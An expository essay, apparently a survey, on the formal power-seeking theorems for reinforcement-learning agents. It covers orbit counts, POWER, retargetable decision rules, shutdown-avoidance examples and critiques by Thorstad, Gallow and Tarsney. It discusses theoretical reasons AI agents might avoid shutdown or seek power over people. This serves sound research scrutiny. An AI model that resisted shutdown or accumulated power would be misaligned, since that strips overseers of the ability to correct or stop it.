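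If the reward of s2 exceeds the better terminal reward by m, an agent that goes north gains m at almost every later step. If the better terminal reward exceeds that of s2 by m, an agent that goes north-east gains only about m in total. So an agent that must move before it learns its reward function should go north, whereas one that already knows its reward function should usually go north-east. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on mean optimal value, while optimality probability behaves more like a median.

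Proposition B.4 extends the result to orbit majorities. At γ = 1, s2 unanimously dominates s3, because every long-run option from s3 is also available from s2. But the distribution with independent uniform rewards is the only member of its orbit, and under that distribution going north-east is more likely to be optimal than going north. Going north therefore lacks an orbit majority for optimality probability, although it leads to at least as much POWER under every reward function.

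The online discussion produced a longer example of the same kind. Five states form a one-way chain. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next, and the last is terminal, like shutdown. The table gives directly calculated results for independent uniform rewards as γ approaches 1.

| State | POWER | Staying is optimal in this state | Moving on is optimal in this state | An agent from state 1 ends up here |
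|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | Always | No next state | 1/5 |

Each step forward reduces the agent's POWER, yet in the first three states most reward functions make it optimal to move on. The reader who proposed the example asked which condition it violated, and complained that the paper did not describe simply which environments its main claim covers. Turner replied that most agents still end up somewhere other than the last state, as the corollary implies. The example violates the condition that the two actions must lead to separate sets of RSDs. An agent that moves on from state 1 can then stay in any of four states, and it can still reach all four if it waits. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this better.

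At an irreversible fork, the action with the majority for optimality also leads to the state with the majority for POWER. If a and a′ lead to RSDs with no state in common, a's set contains a copy of the set for a′, and any other RSD that could be best is separate from both, then a has the majority for optimality under average reward and leads to a state with the majority for POWER at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown is one side of such a fork if an agent that avoids it now cannot reach the same shutdown state later, as when the agent in the eight-state environment goes right. The one-way street has no such fork, even in state 4, because an agent that stays there can still move to shutdown later. Staying in state 4 has the majority for POWER, but the two actions tie on optimality.

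### Decision rules other than optimisation

All these results assume the agent chooses optimally for its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with retargetability, which means changing a parameter of the decision rule can redirect its choices. The parameter is often, but not always, a utility function over outcomes.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter setting under which the rule is more likely to choose from A into one under which it is more likely to choose from B. Different settings remain different after the permutation, so every orbit has at least as many members that favour B as favour A. The permutation need not be an involution, because the definition already requires it to reverse the choice.

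The earlier Pac-Man example, with its six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0, shows how different rules compare. Set A contains only death by ghost, and set B contains the cherry and the apple. Turner and Tadepalli calculate the choices of four rules:

- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility.
- A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility (at temperature 1).
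- A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

The table gives the probability that each rule picks a fruit.

| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
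| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour the fruits by four to two. Turner and Tadepalli give the same two-thirds share for the satisficer, but in their figures two permutations favour the fruits, none favours the ghost and four are ties. The majority relation still holds, because it leaves out ties.

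The minimiser's result is the most informative, since this agent always brings about the outcome with the lowest utility. It still usually survives, because one of the two fruits has the lowest utility more often than the ghost does. So the tendency to survive comes from the number of options, not from skill in choosing among them.

The result extends to any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. That includes an agent that draws a few lotteries at random and takes the best, and one that picks at random from the top tenth. Let p(X | u) be the probability of choosing from X under utility function u, and suppose B contains a copy of A by way of an involution φ. If u favours A over B, then

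p(A | φ·u) = p(φ·A | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(φ·A | φ·u) ≤ p(B | φ·u).

The equalities hold because φ moves lotteries and utilities together, so expected utilities stay the same. The outer inequalities hold because φ·A is part of B. The permuted utility function therefore favours B. As with POWER, n suitable copies give a majority of n to one.

For this to work, φ must map the full set of available lotteries to itself. The earlier example with x, y and w violates this condition because swapping x and y turns b, which leads to y with certainty, into an option the agent does not have.

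Some rules are not retargetable. An agent that always chooses the ghost, whatever its parameter, has no tendency to survive. An agent also needs a way to bring about the outcome it selects. Picking one of the three outcomes at random gives a fruit two thirds of the time, but pressing buttons at random may get the player killed. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

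### An agent that does not know every route

An environment can offer many more options than an agent knows how to use. Turner and colleagues examine this with the environment that has an astronomical number of actions and five final states. From its starting state, half the actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. In the left state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to the fifth.

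For an ideal agent, the right state has the majority for POWER because it offers three final states and the left state offers only two. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the right state's POWER is 3/4 and the left state's is 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error is very unlikely to find either of the two special actions in a reasonable time.

Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for bounded agents, which uses the value of the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal value. For an agent that knows every route except the two special ones, the left state is still worth 2/3, but the right state is worth only 1/2.

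The best first move changes in the same way. Such an agent knows how to reach two final states by going left and one by going right, so left is the better choice with probability 2/3 under these rewards. If it discovers the two special actions, right becomes the better choice with probability 3/5.

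## What the count says about an actual agent

The best first move for a bounded agent depended on which routes it knew. The counts also depend on how the modeler divides the world into states and which reward functions the modeler treats as candidates. To predict what one agent will do, we also need to know how likely each candidate is, and to predict harm we need a reason to think that POWER leads to it.

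### How finely to divide the outcomes

In the three-outcome environment, s1 leads to x and s2 leads to y or z, so s2 has a majority of 2 to 1 when all rewards are different. A more detailed description of the same world might divide x into three situations, x1, x2 and x3, and an agent in s1 might be able to choose among them. The environment would then have seven states. Of the 5,040 permutations of seven different rewards, 3,024 give s1 more POWER and 2,016 give s2 more, a majority of 3 to 2 for s1.

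If chance instead picks the situation, with equal probabilities, the POWER of s1 is the average of three rewards. When one reward is 1 and the rest are 0, the count favors s1 by 3 to 2. When one reward is 0 and the rest are 1, it favors s2 by 3 to 0. The two states are therefore unranked, because the majority depends on the rewards.

Turner has explored a more extreme case, in which an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the image. A version with four pixels and three steps is small enough to count by hand. For three kinds of goal, the table compares dying with flipping the second pixel on the first step. The last column gives the share of every orbit for which flipping the second pixel is guaranteed to be at least as good as dying.

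| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of images | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The final image and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| The sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a dead agent can still choose which pixels to try to flip, and its goal may depend on those choices. Dying then leaves as many outcomes open as surviving does, so the two options tie in every orbit. Turner concludes that the tendency to keep options open is strong for goals about sequences of observations, moderate for rewards on states, and absent for goals that can also depend on the agent's own actions.

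The method was meant to work without facts about the agent's goal. A defender of the method could propose separating two outcomes only if the agent's goal might distinguish them. That rule seems right, but it makes the count depend on such facts.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this dependence on state description to argue that the theorems do not identify a durable threat, meaning one that designers cannot easily fix. In the example, a large closed network called Dreamland replaces ∅ in the eight-state environment. The agent can move between any two states of Dreamland in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of each room, entering it has the majority over going left and over going right.

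The reversal can be very strong. Suppose Dreamland has 400 states and the agent can stay in any of them. The two rooms have four states in total that an agent can keep visiting, so Dreamland can hold 100 separate copies of them. By the theorem on n copies, entering Dreamland maximises long-run average reward for at least 100/101 of every orbit. When ∅ was in Dreamland's place, avoiding shutdown was optimal for at least 3/4 of every orbit.

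Thorstad offers the defender two responses and raises a problem for each. The first is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the threat would not be durable, because designers could deal with it by telling their agents about Dreamland. The second is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If 400 similar states matter no more to the agent than one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

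Neither drawback seems fatal. A defender can accept the theorem about Dreamland without expecting any real agent to go there, because the theorem covers goals that assign 400 unrelated rewards to 400 ways of counting sheep, and few people expect a real agent to have such goals. But the defender then concedes that a count over states is not enough by itself to predict what an agent will do.

The defender can also keep the counting method but give all of Dreamland a single reward, let every other state keep its own, and permute these eight rewards. Dreamland then plays the same role as ∅, and avoiding it is again optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. But this also assumes that the agent draws finer distinctions outside Dreamland than inside it. The assumption is plausible for an agent with goals about the outside world, but it is a claim about goals and can't be inferred from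 the transitions between states.

### Reward functions that someone might specify

Giving Dreamland a single reward also restricts which reward functions are candidates. In the original theorems, by contrast, every permutation of a candidate is also a candidate, an assumption Turner later called unrealistic. Designers usually reward things that they or the agent can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or reaching the end zone in football. Most permutations of such a reward function would give one position a high reward and a nearly identical position a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference.

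If only the reward functions in some set Θ are plausible, we can count only the orbit members in Θ. The usual proof pairs each reward function that favours A with a swapped version that favours B. It still works within Θ if Θ contains the swapped version of each of its members that favours A. Reward functions that favour B need no partner, so adding more of them to Θ doesn't affect the proof, but adding one that favours A can break it, because its swapped version may be implausible.

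This can easily happen in the environment with x1, x2 and x3. Suppose Θ contains only reward functions that give these three states the same reward. One such function gives each of them 4 and gives the other four states 0, 1, 2 and 3. No other value occurs three times, so the 4s stay in place in every member of the orbit inside Θ, and s1 has more POWER for all 24 of those members. If we replace the 4s with −1s, s2 has more POWER for all 24, so neither state has a majority in every orbit.

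Turner solves this by permuting the weights of features instead of the rewards of states. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 all show a triangle, y shows a circle and z shows a star, and the reward of a state is the weight of its shape. Three different weights can be ordered in six ways. The triangle has the highest weight in two of them, and the circle or the star does in the other four. This restores the original 2-to-1 majority for s2, and splitting x no longer affects it.

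Features can also make a majority stronger. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can end up in two states by going left and three by going right, so the theorem for separate state rewards guarantees only that at least half of every orbit favours going right. If the reward depends only on shape, with a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right, the guarantee rises to at least two thirds. The method works when the features respect the symmetry of the environment, meaning that relabelling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling those.

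Amounts of things often fail this test. Suppose x leaves the agent with nothing, y with one unit of iron and z with one unit of coal, and that the reward is a × iron + b × coal. The POWER of s1 is always 0, and that of s2 is the larger of a and b. Whichever weight goes to iron, s2 has more POWER when the weights are 1 and 2, and s1 has more when they are −1 and −2. There is no longer a majority for s2, because swapping the weights of iron and coal cannot turn "nothing" into "some iron".

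Turner illustrates what this means for training with an agent that learns to play StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are 0, training has no effect and the agent soon loses to any reasonable opponent. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, after which its reward is the same whether or not it loses. If at least one weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. A designer who wants a capable player is unlikely to choose only negative weights. So restricting the candidate reward functions can strengthen or weaken the case for survival, and we have to know something about the designer to tell which.

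### Equal counting and equal likelihood

Even with an agreed set of candidates, counting weights every member of an orbit equally, whereas a forecast depends on how likely each member is. Turner and colleagues say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under their conditions. They note that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. They also state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

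A simplicity prior, one alternative to equal weights, gives a reward function a probability of roughly 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Turner argued that power-seeking would keep some probability under such a prior. A program for a permuted reward function can be the original program plus instructions for the permutation. If the instructions take c bits, the permuted version is at least about 2^−c times as likely as the original. The reward functions that favour keeping options open therefore have, in total, at least about 2^−c times the probability of those that do not.

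This bound is weak unless c is small. In an environment with a trillion states, just naming two states to swap can take about 80 bits, and 2^−80 is less than one in 10²³. Turner thought the true figure was probably much higher, since there are many other ways to write a program for a reward function that favours keeping options open.

In an online discussion, one of Turner's coauthors tried to improve the argument by using the number of permuted versions. If each reward function that favours dying has N permuted versions that favour surviving, each only slightly more complex, then the N versions together should be much more likely than the original. A reader objected that the program for each version also has to specify which of the N permutations to apply, which takes log₂ N bits. That makes each version N times less likely, which cancels the advantage of having N of them.

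The coauthor accepted the correction, but still thought power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than the alternative. The reader replied that the program must also represent the environment and check which permutations qualify, which would take far more than 100 bits. The coauthor then retracted the claim. The reader acknowledged that this shows only that the argument fails, not that power-seeking is improbable under a simplicity prior. In 2024, Turner stopped endorsing the essay containing the original bound, saying its technical explanations were correct but its speculation seemed wrong.

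### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad objects more generally that permuted reward functions are "motivationally inert". An agent maximises its own reward function, not a permuted one. For example, an agent in the eight-state environment might value ∅ at 3, the upper and lower left at 2, the lower and upper right at 1, and the other three states at 0, and so prefer shutdown. Only 321 of the 1,680 arrangements counted earlier, which include this agent's reward function, make ∅ strictly best, but that does not change what this agent will do.

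Thorstad suggests that the count is meant to show that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it another arrangement of the same values, and most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. But whether training could easily have done so depends on how the agent acquires its values, and the theorems do not model training or learning.

Thorstad compares this with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it does not follow that this person could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, with values of −150 and −500, helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 permutations. A crime has the highest value in the other three quarters, but a longer list of possible crimes hardly makes the person more likely to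 commit one.

Thorstad describes the orbit majority as a claim about "most involutions", which is not quite right. The definition counts all distinct permuted versions of the reward function, and Thorstad's own formal statement also uses permutations in general. Counting only involutions can change the result. If the only reward is a 1 on ∅, 232 of the 764 involutions of eight states (including the identity) leave it there, and 152 in total move it to the lower right or upper right. Counting involutions would therefore favour ∅ over the lower right state, whereas the orbit favours the lower right state by 2 to 1. Thorstad's objection applies equally well to permutations.

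A defender can reply that the old lady example relies on what we already know about how people acquire their values. For an artificial agent, we would need evidence that training is similarly reliable. Thorstad offers some evidence in response to Stuart Russell's scenario in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about this plan, and it refused and gave moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how a system would act with real control over events. But the defender now also has to argue about training, where the orbit count doesn't help.

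Tarsney shows that even equal likelihood within each orbit might not be enough. Suppose an agent facing three possible outcomes must choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other two with probability 1/2 each, or it can give one outcome probability 3/5 and leave the others with 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for the others, gets expected utility 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/2 and 3/5. Permuting the utilities doesn't change which option either agent prefers. To predict the choice, an observer has to know which kind of agent is more likely, and treating the three outcomes alike cannot determine that.

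### From POWER to harm

Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about whether an agent that seeks POWER harms others. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Turner later noted that the theorems do not directly show that money or social influence is useful for most goals, although Turner expected that such resources would eventually turn out to be forms of POWER.

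Thorstad replies that the theorems about shutdown support a different step in the argument for catastrophe. They might explain why people could not switch off an agent that was trying to disempower humanity, but not why an agent would try to do that. High POWER means that an agent is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want to be in that position to benefit humanity or save the whales. We also can't infer from an agent's preference for more options how much harm it would accept to get them, just as most people would like more money but few would rob a bank for it.

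In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also separates having options from acquiring resources. Gallow replaces orbits with a probability distribution over every desire an agent could have, and asks whether the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a given act from a menu of n. By this test, the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

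The tendency towards more choices resembles the orbit results, but Gallow argues that it only sometimes coincides with gaining power in the ordinary sense. Thorstad takes this further and reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Gallow's distribution is open to the same objection as the count over Dreamland. It treats the agent's satisfaction with one possible world as independent of its satisfaction with any other, and a reader objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Some of Gallow's negative findings may therefore depend on an assumption that would not hold for real goals, just as some positive results about orbits do.

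One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each defer to any topping another proposed. Each can bring about any outcome, so all have absolute power at once. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it, so Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive. The definition of POWER treats other agents as part of the environment and does not distinguish power gained through cooperation from power taken from someone else.

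### Reward functions and learned goals

The discussion so far has treated the reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now warns against. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that changes the system during training, and Turner compares it to a learning rate set separately for each piece of experience. A system rewarded for reaching a coin becomes more likely to do whatever led to the coin, but it does not necessarily come to want coins or rewards. So even if most permuted reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, we cannot infer from this what a system trained on one of them will try to do.

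Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition avoids part of this problem because it does not require a trained agent to be even approximately optimal for its reward. The decision rule can include training, with the reward as input and the trained system's behaviour as output. Turner analyses the StarCraft agent this way. However, researchers then have to find out how the trained behaviour varies with the reward, which is an empirical question for large systems.

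*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* starts instead from the goals an agent learns. It assumes that the agent learns a goal in training and that its behaviour in training is optimal for that goal. The goal need not match the reward function used in training, and many goals may fit the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent might learn to go for the coin or to go for the end of the level. The proof assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit, each equally likely.

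The agent is then in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, so swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another unseen state should not affect how well a goal fits the training data. Shutdown gives its reward only once here, unlike ∅, which gives a reward at every step. So if shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of any reachable state whose expected discounted number of visits could exceed 1. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and any such state makes avoiding shutdown optimal. With n of these states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n+1) of the goals.

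This is an advance on counting every permutation, because the evidence from training now limits which goals are candidates. Some of the same difficulties remain, though:

- A draw with equal chances is possible only if the rewards have an upper limit, which the listed assumptions do not include.
- The swaps might affect the fit with training after all, if an action that the agent never tried there leads to an unseen state.
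- Both of the CoinRun goals follow a simple rule, so they do not give each unseen state an unrelated reward. Swapping the rewards of two unseen states could produce a goal that no training process would be likely to instil.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes the result as still relying on an idealisation, but one of compatibility with training instead of optimality.

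Tarsney's own assumptions are closer to orbit counting, since they make all permutations of a utility function equally likely. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random in this way, and allows that such systems may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power, or harmless if they gain it. But Tarsney thinks exact probabilities matter less than one might suppose, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

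One of Tarsney's results needs no assumption about which goals are likely. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so every utility function, not just a majority, ranks that position at least as high as any other. Real agents could at best come close to absolute power, but a position close enough to it would be nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of reaching such a position might therefore accept large sacrifices or risks, unless its prospects are already very good. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world where many agents limit one another, as people do now, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.
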